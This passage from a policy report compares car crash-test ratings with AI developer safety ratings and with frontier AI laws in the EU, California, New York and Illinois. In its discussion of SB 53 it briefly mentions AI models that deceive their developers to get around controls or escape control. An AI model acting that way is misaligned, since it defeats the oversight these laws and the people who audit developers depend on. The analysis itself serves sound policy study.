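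Researchers would also need many cases. Kahane's comparison based on chest readings drew on 154 deaths and cars from 13 model years to establish a 19 percent difference in risk. AI researchers don't have that long, because new models arrive constantly and the tests soon become too easy. Stanford HAI's *Technical Performance* reports that evaluations intended to be challenging for years are now saturated in months. As of September 2025, the AILuminate grades MLCommons displayed were for models such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which developers had already replaced with newer ones.

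Researchers may never be able to check whether test scores predict the worst harms. If an AI-assisted biological attack happens once in several decades, there will be too few attacks to compare with test scores. Regulators will have to rely on experiments with substitutes and on arguments about how an attack would unfold. They could reasonably set a cautious limit on that basis, but it wouldn't have the kind of support that the 60 g limit on chest acceleration has.

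Common harms are more promising to study. Fraud, self-harm and bad medical advice happen often enough that a researcher could in principle find out whether they are rarer among people who use models with better grades. The study would need developers' records of who used which model, and records from hospitals, banks or the police of what happened to those people afterwards. It would also need a way to combine these records without exposing private conversations, which is harder than looking up a car's registration.

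## Whether developers and buyers respond to ratings

Anyone shopping for a car can use its safety rating. It is less obvious who AI safety ratings are for, and the best-known ones grade companies instead of models.

### From the crash test to the showroom

Many car buyers learn about crash tests secondhand. GAO noted in 2005 that Consumer Reports and *The Car Book*, a buyer's guide, used NHTSA's results in their own ratings and reached more people than the agency did. Many carmakers advertised their five-star ratings on television. Since 2006 they have had to show the stars on new vehicles' window stickers, according to *Safety Ratings*, by the motoring association AAA. Insurers already know what each model costs them in claims, so a new rating probably affects advertising more than premiums.

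IIHS has telephoned dealers to try to measure how its ratings affect sales. *Consumer Response to Vehicle Safety Ratings* describes surveys that followed the first results of the IIHS small overlap test. The Volvo S60 was one of two models to earn the top rating in August 2012. According to *Survey of Volvo dealers about effects of small overlap frontal crash test*, dealers who gave figures reported 41 percent more S60 sales in the week after the announcement than in the week before, and 18 percent more sales of all Volvos.

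The following May, the Subaru Forester was the only small SUV to earn a good rating. According to IIHS's *Subaru, Volvo dealers report sales boost from good crash test ratings*, Forester sales rose 14 percent, while sales of the Jeep Patriot, which got a poor rating, fell 2 percent.

This is weak evidence. The figures come from dealers, compare one week with the next, and don't show whether buyers paid more for a safer car. A discount or advertising campaign in the same week could have produced some of the increase. IIHS changes the requirements for its safety awards from year to year, so a car can gain or lose an award without changing. Researchers could get better evidence by studying the sales of such cars, because any change in sales is easier to attribute to the award.

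The Jeep result is more awkward for supporters of ratings. *Effects of small overlap frontal crash test results on vehicle sales* reports that the poor rating did not change sales of the Patriot or interest in it. Five small SUVs got the lowest rating, so shoppers may not have noticed the Patriot in particular. But the result supports the earlier worry that a maker can ignore a bad score without losing sales.

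A small increase in sales can cover the cost of a safer design. Suppose a carmaker sells 100,000 cars a year at a profit of $2,000 each, and a stronger structure would add $50 to the cost of each car. The company would break even if sales rose by 2.6 percent. A 14 percent increase that lasted only ten weeks would be enough, because it would add about 2.7 percent to the year's sales.

### People in the other car

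Buyers have much less reason to pay for the protection of strangers. Extra weight, for example, helps protect a vehicle's own occupants but increases the danger to people in a lighter vehicle it hits. If a 5,000-pound SUV and a 2,500-pound car, each traveling at 30 mph, collide head-on and lock together, the wreck continues at 10 mph in the SUV's original direction. The SUV's velocity changes by 20 mph and the car's by 40.

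In NHTSA's frontal test, each vehicle hits a rigid wall at 35 mph, so its speed changes by at least that much whatever it weighs. Two vehicles with the same star rating can therefore give very different protection when they hit each other. GAO cites a 2003 NHTSA study which found that frontal collisions between cars and light trucks or vans killed almost four times as many people in the cars as in the trucks or vans.

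More accurate information could make this problem worse. A buyer who understood the calculation would have a selfish reason to choose the SUV, which would endanger people in smaller cars. Researchers told GAO about ways to rate the damage a vehicle does to others, such as putting sensors in the test wall, but a buyer would gain nothing personally from choosing one that does less.

Carmakers instead dealt with part of the problem through a voluntary agreement with IIHS. Several companies promised to line up the fronts of their large vehicles with those of small ones by September 2009. The industry estimated that better matching could reduce occupant deaths by 16 to 28 percent. The companies accepted a common requirement and a deadline, as they later did with automatic braking, so no company had to be the only one asking customers to pay for the change.

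Car safety ratings suggest a way for ratings to protect people other than the buyer. Euro NCAP at first gave cars separate pedestrian stars, which a buyer could ignore. In 2009 it made pedestrian protection part of the overall rating. A buyer who wants a five-star car for his own safety now also gets one that is less dangerous to pedestrians, and a maker that wants to advertise five stars has to build one. But the European Union had begun to require pedestrian protection in 2005, so softer car fronts can't be credited to the rating alone.

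### The AI Safety Index

The closest thing to a star rating for AI developers is the *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on large-scale risks from technology. It grades nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas: risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, existential safety (plans for controlling AI more capable than people), governance, and information sharing.

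The institute collects public documents, benchmark results and news reports, and sends each company a survey. Seven outside experts then give letter grades in the areas they know. They decide for themselves how much each indicator matters. The institute converts the letters to numbers, from 4.3 for an A+ to 0 for an F, and averages them:

area score = average of the reviewers' grades

overall score = average of the six area scores

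A company with an A in five areas and an F in existential safety would average 3.33, a B+, because the index, unlike Euro NCAP, has no minimum for each area. Companies also earn credit for answering the institute's survey and for endorsing a statement against superintelligence that the institute organized, so the index partly measures agreement with the institute.

The first edition of the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index*, published in December 2024, gave Anthropic a C and Meta an F, with four other companies in between. The second edition came out in summer 2025.

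| Company | Summer 2025 | Winter 2025 | Summer 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ (2.64) | C+ | C+ (2.66) |
| OpenAI | C (2.10) | C+ | C (2.28) |
| Google DeepMind | C- (1.76) | C | C (2.01) |
| Meta | D (1.06) | D | D+ (1.32) |
| Z.ai (formerly Zhipu AI) | F (0.62) | D | D- (0.88) |
| Alibaba Cloud | | D- | D- (0.87) |
| xAI | D (1.23) | D | F (0.65) |
| DeepSeek | F (0.37) | D | F (0.47) |
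| Mistral | | | F (0.33) |

Six of the seven companies in both summer editions improved, but only slightly. The average for all seven, including xAI's large fall, rose from 1.40 to 1.47. OpenAI dropped from C+ to C, but its score of 2.28 was only 0.02 short of a C+, and one passage in the 2026 text lists it as a C+. Changes this small could come from the grading, since only four of the 2025 reviewers were still on the panel a year later and the institute had added indicators on military use and major safety incidents.

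The grades for separate areas are more informative. Five of the seven companies got better grades for their safety frameworks, and only xAI got a worse one. Four improved in risk assessment, and none declined. Five got worse grades for current harms, though the new indicators probably explain part of that. Four got worse grades for information sharing, but the institute had moved lobbying into that area from governance. OpenAI and Google DeepMind then got better grades for governance.

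In 2025 the institute also advised each company on how to raise its grade "with relatively modest effort", so we can check whether the companies followed the advice.

| Advice in summer 2025 | Situation in summer 2026 |
|---|---|
| Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI: publish a full whistleblowing policy | Only Anthropic had done so |
| Meta: assess risks more thoroughly | Meta had run more internal and external tests |
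| xAI: strengthen its draft safety framework | Framework grade fell from D+ to D |
| Z.ai and DeepSeek: publish a safety framework | Neither had done so |
| Google DeepMind: coordinate its safety team with Google's policy team | Reviewers still saw a gap between its leader's statements and Google's lobbying |
| All companies: publish a concrete plan for controlling very advanced AI | Reviewers found no explicit strategy even at the three leaders |

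The companies mostly made the easier changes, if they made any. Publishing a policy takes much less work than producing a credible plan for controlling a machine smarter than its makers. The industry went backward on one expensive kind of test. In 2025, Anthropic was the only company that had used human volunteers to test whether its model increased biological risks, and in 2026 reviewers found no such trial for any company's flagship model.

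Even Anthropic's new whistleblowing policy may have had little to do with the index. California's Senate Bill 53, which includes whistleblower protections, became law between the two summer editions. The Future of Life Institute links the newer safety frameworks to approaching American and European deadlines. Z.ai and DeepSeek, which operate under Chinese rules that place less emphasis on such frameworks, got similar advice and still had none a year later. This suggests that the law influenced companies more than the grades did, although Chinese companies may also care less about a Western non-profit's opinion.

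The reviewers' main complaint in 2026 was that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped promises to pause. Anthropic's grade for its framework still rose from C to B- over the year, because reviewers judged the rest of the document the most detailed in the industry.

Bad publicity about a single embarrassing fact may influence developers more than a rating does. The Future of Life Institute reports that OpenAI published its whistleblowing policy only after journalists revealed its restrictive non-disparagement clauses. Companies dislike getting a C, but the grade is unlikely to cause a scandal when no company has a B.

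### Grades for transparency

Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models had already created a narrower rating, the Foundation Model Transparency Index. A developer's score is the number of facts it discloses from a list of 100, such as where its training data came from or how much computing power it used. A developer can therefore score well even if its model is dangerous, as long as it describes the model honestly.

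In October 2023 the researchers looked for this information themselves, and ten developers averaged 37. For the May 2024 edition they asked developers to submit reports, and fourteen developers averaged 58. The two averages are not directly comparable, because the method had changed and the second group included developers that had chosen to take part. But developers disclosed new information on an average of about 17 indicators during the process, so the index clearly got some facts published, partly because the researchers asked specific questions and gave credit for answers.

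The improvement didn't last, and in December 2025 the average score was about 40. The researchers had revised the indicators, which makes the two scores hard to compare, but if developers had kept competing on transparency, they should have been better prepared for harder questions. Disclosure can also help competitors and give lawyers evidence for copyright suits, so developers have reasons to stop disclosing once the publicity fades.

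### Scoring the safety frameworks

*A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* (2024) expresses the hope that grades would start a race among developers. It argues that many AI companies want people to see them as responsible, and might improve a framework after a poor grade if the grade was public and people considered it legitimate.

Stelling, Murray and colleagues at SaferAI, a non-profit that had published earlier ratings, scored twelve companies' safety frameworks in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025). They used 65 criteria taken from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Each criterion gets a score from 0 percent, if the framework doesn't mention it, to 100 percent. A firm promise scores higher than a statement that the company "may consider" something. The overall score is the average of four scores, for identifying risks, analyzing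 them, treating them and governing the process. Anthropic had the highest overall score, 34 percent, from component scores of 26, 21, 41 and 49 percent. Cohere had the lowest, 8 percent, and the median was 18 percent.

A company that copied the best existing answer to every criterion would score 54 percent, so low scores can't all be due to unsolved science. The company's lead over the median would be largest in governance, where banks and airlines have long used risk committees and internal auditors. Seven of the twelve frameworks don't mention internal audits.

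Two companies revised their frameworks while Stelling and colleagues were working, and both weakened some commitments. In its February 2025 draft, xAI committed to outside testing of its safeguards. In the final version in August, it said only that it "may" give outside testers fuller versions of its publications. One of Google DeepMind's thresholds had given a doubling of the pace of AI research as an example, and its replacement mentions no number. Google DeepMind also allowed itself to consider how much risk a model adds beyond what competitors' models already create.

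xAI made its changes a month after the ratings had received press attention. Semafor's *AI risk management practices are severely lacking* (2025) covered SaferAI's results the day after their release, and the Future of Life Institute had told xAI to strengthen the draft that same week. A month is too short for a company to rethink its safety program, but it is long enough to leave a promise in a document.

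The rating and the law may give companies opposite incentives. Stelling and colleagues give higher ratings for precise promises, but Senate Bill 53 allows fines of up to $1 million when a company violates its own framework, so a lawyer worried about the fine will prefer "may" to "will" in the framework's wording. A legal deadline can therefore explain both why more companies publish frameworks and why some of the wording gets vaguer.

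The scores cover only what the documents promise, so outsiders can't tell whether a new version reflects worse practice. A careful company that puts little in writing would score badly. xAI released Grok 4 without a model card after promising to share its test results, and the framework score doesn't count the broken promise.

The ratings also differ on which companies are safer. Stelling and colleagues put Meta one point ahead of Google DeepMind, while the AI Safety Index puts Google DeepMind well ahead of Meta. Both could be right, because Stelling and colleagues score promises, while the Index also covers research and conduct. But a company can advertise whichever result it prefers. G42, an Emirati company, came third in Stelling and colleagues' ratings with 24 percent. The researchers disclose that SaferAI had helped write G42's framework.

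### Who might use an AI rating

Stelling and colleagues suggest that their scores could be useful to regulators, investors and companies that build products on AI models. This is reasonable, but there is little public evidence that any of them has changed a decision because of such a score.

Business customers are the most promising audience for safety ratings. Many already ask software suppliers for an independent security audit before signing a contract, so they have staff who could interpret a rating. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) treated the results as a question of how well suppliers govern themselves and warned that the grades don't certify how safely any model performs. This seriously limits their use to buyers, because a company grade can't help a hospital choose between two models from the same developer or judge whether an update made its current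 model worse.

Government purchasers could have more influence because they buy a lot and are supposed to consider the public interest, but they don't always want more safeguards. According to the Future of Life Institute, the Pentagon demanded unrestricted use of Anthropic's model, and Anthropic gave up the contract over concerns about autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance. A high score for restraint would have counted against the company with that customer.

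Insurers would have a direct interest in a rating that predicted claims, but grades for whistleblowing policy or information sharing are too loosely related to claims for insurers to base premiums on them. Similarly, investors might care about lawsuits over chatbots that allegedly encouraged suicide, but a fast-growing company can be a good investment even if it gets a D for safety.

Developers may worry most about how their own staff react to a rating, because skilled researchers are scarce and can leave for a rival. Employees at Google DeepMind have objected to military contracts, and employees at several developers signed the letter about slowing frontier AI. But they were reacting to things they knew about their own companies. Employees would learn little from a rating that they couldn't learn at work, but it could help job seekers choose a company.

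### Which harms a rating can reduce

A customer has good reason to use a rating of harms he would suffer himself, such as unreliable answers or leaked data, and car ratings work best for harms of this kind. Suppose one AI service has a 1 percent annual chance of leaking a company's files, another has a 0.2 percent chance, and a leak would cost the company $5 million. The expected annual losses are $50,000 and $10,000, so the safer service is worth up to $40,000 a year more. If the company trusts the numbers, it will pay for safety without any law, and the developer will have a reason to provide it.

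Suppose the first service is also more likely to help a stranger make a weapon. The company expects to lose almost nothing from this, so it has no financial reason to pay for the safer service. If the safer service wrongly refuses 2 percent of ordinary requests from the company's employees, the company has a reason to avoid it.

A public ranking of safeguards, such as the one in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, may embarrass the developer at the bottom, but it also shows attackers whose safeguards are weakest.

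Some harms fall between these two cases. If a chatbot encourages a teenager to harm himself, the victim is a user, but he probably didn't compare safety scores before using it. Parents and schools might compare them if they controlled which service he used and the rating covered long conversations. A business that runs its own chatbot has a reason to care about harm to the public when it expects the victims to sue.

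A rater could also follow Euro NCAP and combine both kinds of harm in one grade, with a minimum score for each. A developer that wanted a top grade to show hospitals and banks would need a model that resists weapons requests as well as protects data. This could work for developers that sell to cautious businesses. It would have little effect on a developer that gives its model away or competes on having few restrictions.

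## What existing laws require of frontier developers

The European Union's AI Act and the new frontier AI laws in California, New York and Illinois are legally binding, unlike safety ratings, which developers can ignore. But none of these laws requires a developer to show that its model meets a set threshold on a specified test before releasing it. Crash-test rules for cars set such a threshold, a limit of 1,000 on the head injury score.

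The three state laws mainly set process standards. The European law comes closer to requiring a result because it obliges developers to reduce serious risks, but it doesn't specify by how much.

| | European Union | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Law | AI Act | SB 53 | RAISE Act | SB 315 |
| Start | Duties August 2025, fines August 2026 | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027, with safety frameworks and audits from 2028 |
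| Computation used in training | Over 10^25 operations | Over 10^26 | Over 10^26 | Over 10^26 |
| Annual revenue for the full duties | No minimum | Over $500 million | Over $500 million | Over $500 million |
| Outside check | External evaluators, for signatories of a code | None required | None required | Annual audit |
| Deadline for reporting a serious incident | 2 to 15 days under the code | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
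| Largest penalty | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

### Numbers that decide who is covered

The most precise numbers in these laws measure the size of the training run and of the company, not the safety of the model. A common approximation for the amount of computation is:

training operations ≈ 6 × weights in the model × pieces of text it trains on

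Training a model with 400 billion weights on 20 trillion pieces of text takes about 4.8 × 10^25 operations. The EU would presume that the model poses a systemic risk, but the American laws wouldn't treat it as a frontier model. Training it on 50 trillion pieces of text would take 1.2 × 10^26 operations, and all four laws would then cover it.

Legislators like to measure models by training computation because a developer can calculate it before training starts. But it is a poor guide to danger, since developers keep finding ways to get more ability from the same computation. One way is distillation, in which a small model learns from a large model's answers. New York's law originally covered some distilled models that cost at least $5 million to make, according to Mondaq's *New York Enacts RAISE Act For AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate*. The final version uses California's thresholds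 instead.

In all three states, a developer with a large enough model but less revenue still has to publish basic facts about the model and report serious incidents. It doesn't have to write a safety framework, so the states exempt it from most of what they require of Anthropic or OpenAI.

### California's self-written frameworks

*California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an entry in the AGORA database of AI laws, reproduces the text of the California statute. A large developer must publish and follow a safety framework that describes how it approaches ten subjects. These include the thresholds it uses to recognize dangerous abilities, its safeguards, its use of outside evaluators, its protection of unreleased models from theft, and the risks of using a model inside the company.

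The law addresses catastrophic risk, which it defines as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion of damage. The incident must involve the model giving expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human supervision, or escaping control. A chatbot that encouraged 60 teenagers to harm themselves in 60 separate conversations wouldn't meet this definition.

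The statute doesn't set how likely a catastrophe may be before a developer has to act. One company could accept a chance of one in 1,000 and another could insist on one in a million, and both could comply if they described their approaches truthfully and followed them. Carmakers, by contrast, can't choose their own limit on the head injury score.

By the time it releases a new model, a large developer must publish a summary of its risk assessments, their results, and how much outside evaluators were involved. It can do this in a system card. The developer must also send California's Office of Emergency Services a nonpublic summary of the risks from using its models internally, every three months or on another reasonable schedule it chooses.

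Some duties apply whatever the company has promised. A developer can't make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, although the law excuses reasonable statements made in good faith. It can't punish safety employees for reporting serious dangers. It must report a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury.

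The definition of a critical safety incident is narrow. The theft of a model or a loss of control over it counts only if somebody is killed or injured. The attack on Hugging Face apparently hurt nobody, so to count, it would probably have to fit the category for models that deceive their developers to get around controls. That category covers only deception that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk, and it excludes evaluations designed to provoke such behavior. Lawyers could dispute whether the attack qualifies, which helps explain why OpenAI later asked for clearer reporting rules.

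Only the attorney general can sue under the act, and the penalty can't exceed $1 million per violation. The act doesn't authorize the state to take a model off the market, whereas NHTSA can force a recall. If keeping a promise would delay a release and cost a company $50 million, the fine alone is a weak reason to keep it. The company may worry more about the risk of bad publicity and of having the broken promise used against it in other lawsuits.

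The first public dispute under the law concerned the wording of a framework. Fortune reported in February 2026 that the Midas Project, a watchdog group, had accused OpenAI of releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards its own framework required for a model with high cyber ability. OpenAI replied that the wording was ambiguous and that the safeguards applied only if such a model could also work autonomously for long periods. A carmaker accused of exceeding a head injury limit could dispute the measurement, but it couldn't claim to have intended a different limit, because it doesn't set the limit.

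Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) predicted that enforcement would depend on news reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. The Midas complaint fits that prediction. Outsiders can read a company's framework and system card, but they usually can't see what the company did after writing the framework and before publishing the card.

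### New York's two versions

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act began as a stricter law. The text that Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025 required developers to test whether a model created an "unreasonable risk" of critical harm before releasing it. Critical harm meant at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion in damage. Mondaq's *New York's RAISE Act* notes that the act didn't quantify "unreasonable risk." The original text also required an annual independent audit.

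When Hochul signed the RAISE Act, she objected that it would impose broad obligations "without adequate specificity", as quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). She had already agreed with legislators to change it, and she signed the amendments in March 2026. They cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million for a first violation and from $30 million to $3 million for later ones, according to IAPP's *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill*. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* concludes that New York and California now require identical frameworks and transparency reports.

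Hochul had a point about the first version, because a company can't know in advance whether a prosecutor will consider a one-in-10,000 chance of disaster unreasonable. Courts apply similarly vague standards in negligence cases, but usually after an accident, with the facts in front of them. Still, the legislature could have kept the test and told a regulator to define it. Instead, it adopted California's approach and gave up the part of the law that most resembled a limit set by someone other than the developer.

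The final act gives New York a stronger regulator than California has. The Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust (DIGIT), inside the state's Department of Financial Services, will charge developers fees, write rules and publish an annual report on AI safety. Developers must report an incident within 72 hours even if they only reasonably believe it has happened, according to the New York State Senate's *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law*. Infobae's *Multas de hasta USD 3 millones y reportes en 72 horas* (2026) adds that any member of the public can report a suspected incident.

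DIGIT could use its power to write rules to make the duties more precise without a new statute, for example by specifying what a risk summary has to contain. A rule that set a maximum level of danger would be harder to defend in court, since the legislature wrote a law about plans and disclosure. Hochul said in September that the state was also considering requiring emergency shutdown mechanisms, which would be a rule about equipment, like the one for seat belts.

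New York can't yet have punished anyone under the RAISE Act because the act's duties start on 1 January 2027, but it has been preparing to enforce them. According to National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act*, the state's attorney general announced an AI enforcement unit on 17 November 2026, and the state had opened a registration portal by late November. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* reports that large developers must register by 1 January and that a spokesperson wouldn't explain how the state would act against those that don't.

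The same article describes a new state research center at Binghamton University, with $55 million in backing, that will evaluate advanced AI systems and help DIGIT review the companies' frameworks. If its staff have the expertise and enough access, they could tell the public when a framework is too weak. The law doesn't appear to require a company to strengthen its framework in response to the center's criticism.

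### Audits in Illinois

Illinois passed its law with little opposition, by 52 votes to 5 in the state Senate and 110 to 0 in the House (LegiScan, *IL SB0315*, 2026). Governor JB Pritzker signed it in July 2026, making Illinois the first state to require outside audits of frontier developers, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026).

Most of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* copies California's law. Its main addition is that, from January 2028, each large developer must hire an independent auditor every year. Neither company can have a financial interest in the other, and the developer can't make payment depend on the result. The developer must give the auditor the material reasonably needed for the audit, including unredacted versions of what it has published, but it can forbid copying or note-taking and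 require the auditor to read everything on the developer's premises.

The auditor must report whether the developer has substantially complied, describe any material deviations and assess the developer's internal controls. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) contrasts this audit requirement with earlier laws that rely on companies to describe their own compliance.

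The audit should catch a company that skips a test it promised to run, but not necessarily one that never promised the test. Suppose one developer makes 40 demanding promises and keeps 38, while another makes five easy ones and keeps them all. The first gets an audit report listing two deviations, and possibly a fine, while the second gets a clean report. Anyone who read only the audit summaries could easily conclude that the second company was safer.

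A developer must also file a disclosure statement to develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in Illinois. This is the law's nearest equivalent to a ban on selling cars that don't comply, but a developer meets the requirement by filing paperwork. The additional penalty is $1,000 for each day without a correct filing, so a company that went a year without one would owe $365,000, plus any unpaid fees.

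### California's rules for auditors

In September 2026, California enacted two laws on who may audit AI systems. Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney's *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks* calls SB 813 a "first-in-the-nation framework" for independent assessments. The law gives a state agency until January 2028 to write criteria for designating independent verification organizations, which would assess the risks of AI systems.

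The text reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) is more modest than the announcement. It states that no developer has to hire one of these organizations or undergo an audit. If a developer is audited and someone later sues over harm from the system, the audit is relevant evidence but doesn't settle the case. This gives companies some reason to pay for an assessment without granting them immunity if it is favorable.

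An earlier draft also covered assessments against an "advanced safety standard", according to an analysis by the California State Assembly. Such a standard could have worked rather like the top grade in a rating, because companies could have chosen to pursue it and advertised their success. The final law contains neither an advanced standard nor a minimum one.

From January 2029, AB 1405 requires anyone selling audits of compliance with California's AI laws to register with the state. CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) reproduces the act's rules, which bar auditors from checking their own work and from assigning anyone who had a major role in the same work at the company during the previous year. An auditor that breaks these rules can lose its registration. The audit report goes to the company that paid for it, and the act doesn't require the company to publish it.

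An auditor must follow widely recognized industry standards "to the extent appropriate standards are available". Financial auditors check companies against detailed accounting rules, but for many dangers from frontier models, an AI auditor would have little to use beyond the developer's own framework. The quality of the audit would therefore depend on that framework.

### Europe's duty to reduce risk

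The EU's AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, treats a general-purpose model as having systemic risk if its abilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The law presumes this of any model trained using more than 10^25 operations. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of knowing that its model meets or will meet this condition, but can argue that the model doesn't pose systemic risk.

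Article 55 requires the developer to evaluate the model using standardized protocols and tools that reflect the state of the art, and to test it with deliberate attacks. The developer must also "assess and mitigate possible systemic risks", report serious incidents and adequately protect the model against theft. These duties apply regardless of what the developer has promised, so a weak plan isn't a complete defense. The requirement for standardized protocols could eventually support a common test, like a crash test for cars, but the Act doesn't name the tests or set passing scores.

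The details are mostly in the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts finished in July 2025. Signing is voluntary. A company that signs can use the code to show that it complies with the Act, while one that refuses must show compliance another way. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google signed the whole code, xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta refused to sign.

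Signatories must examine four dangers in every case: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. They must define measurable risk levels for their models and decide in advance which are acceptable. If a model's risk isn't acceptable, they can't go ahead with it. This is stricter than California's requirement that developers describe their approach, but each company still proposes its own criteria.

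The code also requires independent external evaluators to test a model, in addition to the developer's own tests, with two exceptions. A developer doesn't need external evaluators if the model is similarly safe to, or safer than, one that has already been through the process. It can also go ahead without them if it can't find qualified evaluators despite an early search, such as a public call open for 20 business days, but it must then allow for the extra uncertainty. The second exception is realistic while there are few qualified evaluators, but a developer in a hurry would have little reason to make its call attractive to them.

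The Commission can judge all of this for itself. It can demand documents, appoint experts to evaluate a model, and require access to the model for the evaluation. If an evaluation raises serious concerns about systemic risk, it can require the developer to reduce the risk, and it can restrict, withdraw or recall the model. None of the three state laws gives a regulator all of these powers.

The Commission has been able to fine these developers since 2 August 2026. It can fine a company with €20 billion in worldwide turnover up to €600 million. California's attorney general would have to prove about 600 violations and obtain the largest possible penalty for each to reach a similar sum. Developers have until August 2027 to bring models already on the market before August 2025 into compliance, so the Commission has had little time to establish what it will tolerate.

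The public also learns less than the regulator under the European system. Developers send the Commission a detailed report on each model, but under the code they publish a summary only where that is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk. A European inspector may therefore know much more about a model than any independent rater.

### The White House accord

Donald Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. The Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026) reports that the accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a committee of each company's board. Trump called it "morally binding", according to NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026), but it is voluntary and nobody can enforce it in court.

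The accord and the Illinois law both rely on outside auditors, but only the Illinois law allows fines for developers that don't hire one and requires developers to publish the auditor's report and explain any redactions. A company that abandoned the accord would face embarrassment and perhaps the president's anger.

The carmakers' pledge on automatic braking shows that an unenforceable agreement can work. But that pledge had a measurable target, and NHTSA and IIHS published each company's progress, so the public could see that Maserati was at 71 percent. It is much harder to measure how far a company has got in putting robust internal controls in place.

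### The threat of federal override

The federal government has been trying to stop states from regulating AI on their own. In December 2025, Trump signed an executive order directing agencies to challenge state laws that interfered with a "minimally burdensome national standard". An executive order can't repeal a state statute, so the administration needs a court to strike the laws down or Congress to override them. Illinois still adopted its law seven months after the order.

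By late 2026 the more serious threat to state AI laws was in Congress, where the draft Senate bill on unsafe models would also override them. The effect on safety would depend on what replaced them. A federal duty of care with power to block a model would be stronger than SB 53. But a federal law that copied SB 53 and overrode Illinois's law would remove the only compulsory audits in the country. Amodei's proposal would avoid this by letting states set stricter rules than the federal minimum.

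California and Illinois allow developers to meet some state requirements by complying with federal ones. In California, a developer can satisfy the duty to report incidents by following an equivalent federal rule that the state has approved. Illinois would accept federal compliance more broadly, but only if the federal rules also required comparable independent audits.

For now, the states' rules have effects well beyond their borders. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the three laws as a "de facto national compliance standard" because developers offer the same models everywhere. That description is fair if "standard" means a common set of documents, but the laws don't produce a common level of safety.

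### The case for letting developers write the plan

These laws mostly bind developers to plans they write themselves. The legislatures specified what the plans must cover, set reporting deadlines, protected whistleblowers and banned misleading statements, but they let the companies decide how much danger is acceptable. Europe is a partial exception, since the Commission can reject a company's judgment about risk.

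The best reason for this design is that there is no agreed measure to replace it. NHTSA could set numerical limits for cars because it had crash dummies, injury research and a repeatable crash test. A legislature that wanted a numerical limit on how much a model can help with biological weapons would have to choose a test whose connection to real attacks is unknown. If it chose badly, developers would work to improve their scores on the wrong test, and a dangerous model that scored well would have the state's approval.

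Self-written plans also let each developer respond to dangers that legislators haven't heard of. Because the plans are public, governments can compare them and learn which methods work before making any of them compulsory. California's legislature gave a similar reason in its findings, citing the value of building a "robust and transparent evidence environment" for policy.

One objection is that a company can set itself an easy target. Stelling and colleagues' scores showed that many companies could write much stronger plans just by copying the best parts of existing ones. But a law that penalizes companies only for breaking promises they have made gives them a reason to leave promises out of their plans.

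A company can also weaken its plan after publishing it. Under California's SB 53, it can make a material change without anyone's permission, as long as it publishes the change and a justification within 30 days. About eight weeks after the law took effect, Anthropic dropped its unconditional pledge to pause. The law would have required an explanation if the pledge had been part of the company's framework under SB 53, but Anthropic gave a lengthy one anyway.

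The lack of an agreed measure justifies only some of this freedom. A legislature can require every developer to test for biological, cyber and loss-of-control risks, let outsiders repeat the most important tests, and wait for the results before release, all without setting a passing score. These would still be process standards, but a company couldn't leave them out of its plan. Europe's code already requires much of this from companies that sign it. The states could copy those parts without waiting for better science.

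### Material for public ratings

Anyone rating frontier developers can already use these laws, because they require companies to publish documents on a regular schedule and penalize serious falsehoods in them. The AI Safety Index depends partly on a survey that companies can decline to answer, whereas SB 53 requires large developers to publish risk summaries.

| Disclosure | Who can see it | What a rater could learn |
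|---|---|---|
| State-required safety frameworks | Everyone, with redactions | How strong and specific the promises are |
| Risk summaries for new models in the three states | Everyone, with redactions | What the developer tested and whether outsiders took part |
| Illinois audit reports, from 2028 | Everyone, with redactions | Which promises the company broke |
| Incident reports in California and Illinois | Officials, with combined figures in annual public reports | The number of incidents across the industry |
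| State summaries of risks from internal use | Officials | Nothing directly |
| Model reports under the European code | The Commission, with some public summaries | Results for the four required dangers, if the summary includes them |

Illinois will require the risk summaries in a machine-readable format, so a rater could collect them automatically. But the law doesn't specify common headings or tests. One developer might report how much its model helped novices in a laboratory, while another might report a score on multiple-choice biology questions. A rater couldn't use those results to compare the models.

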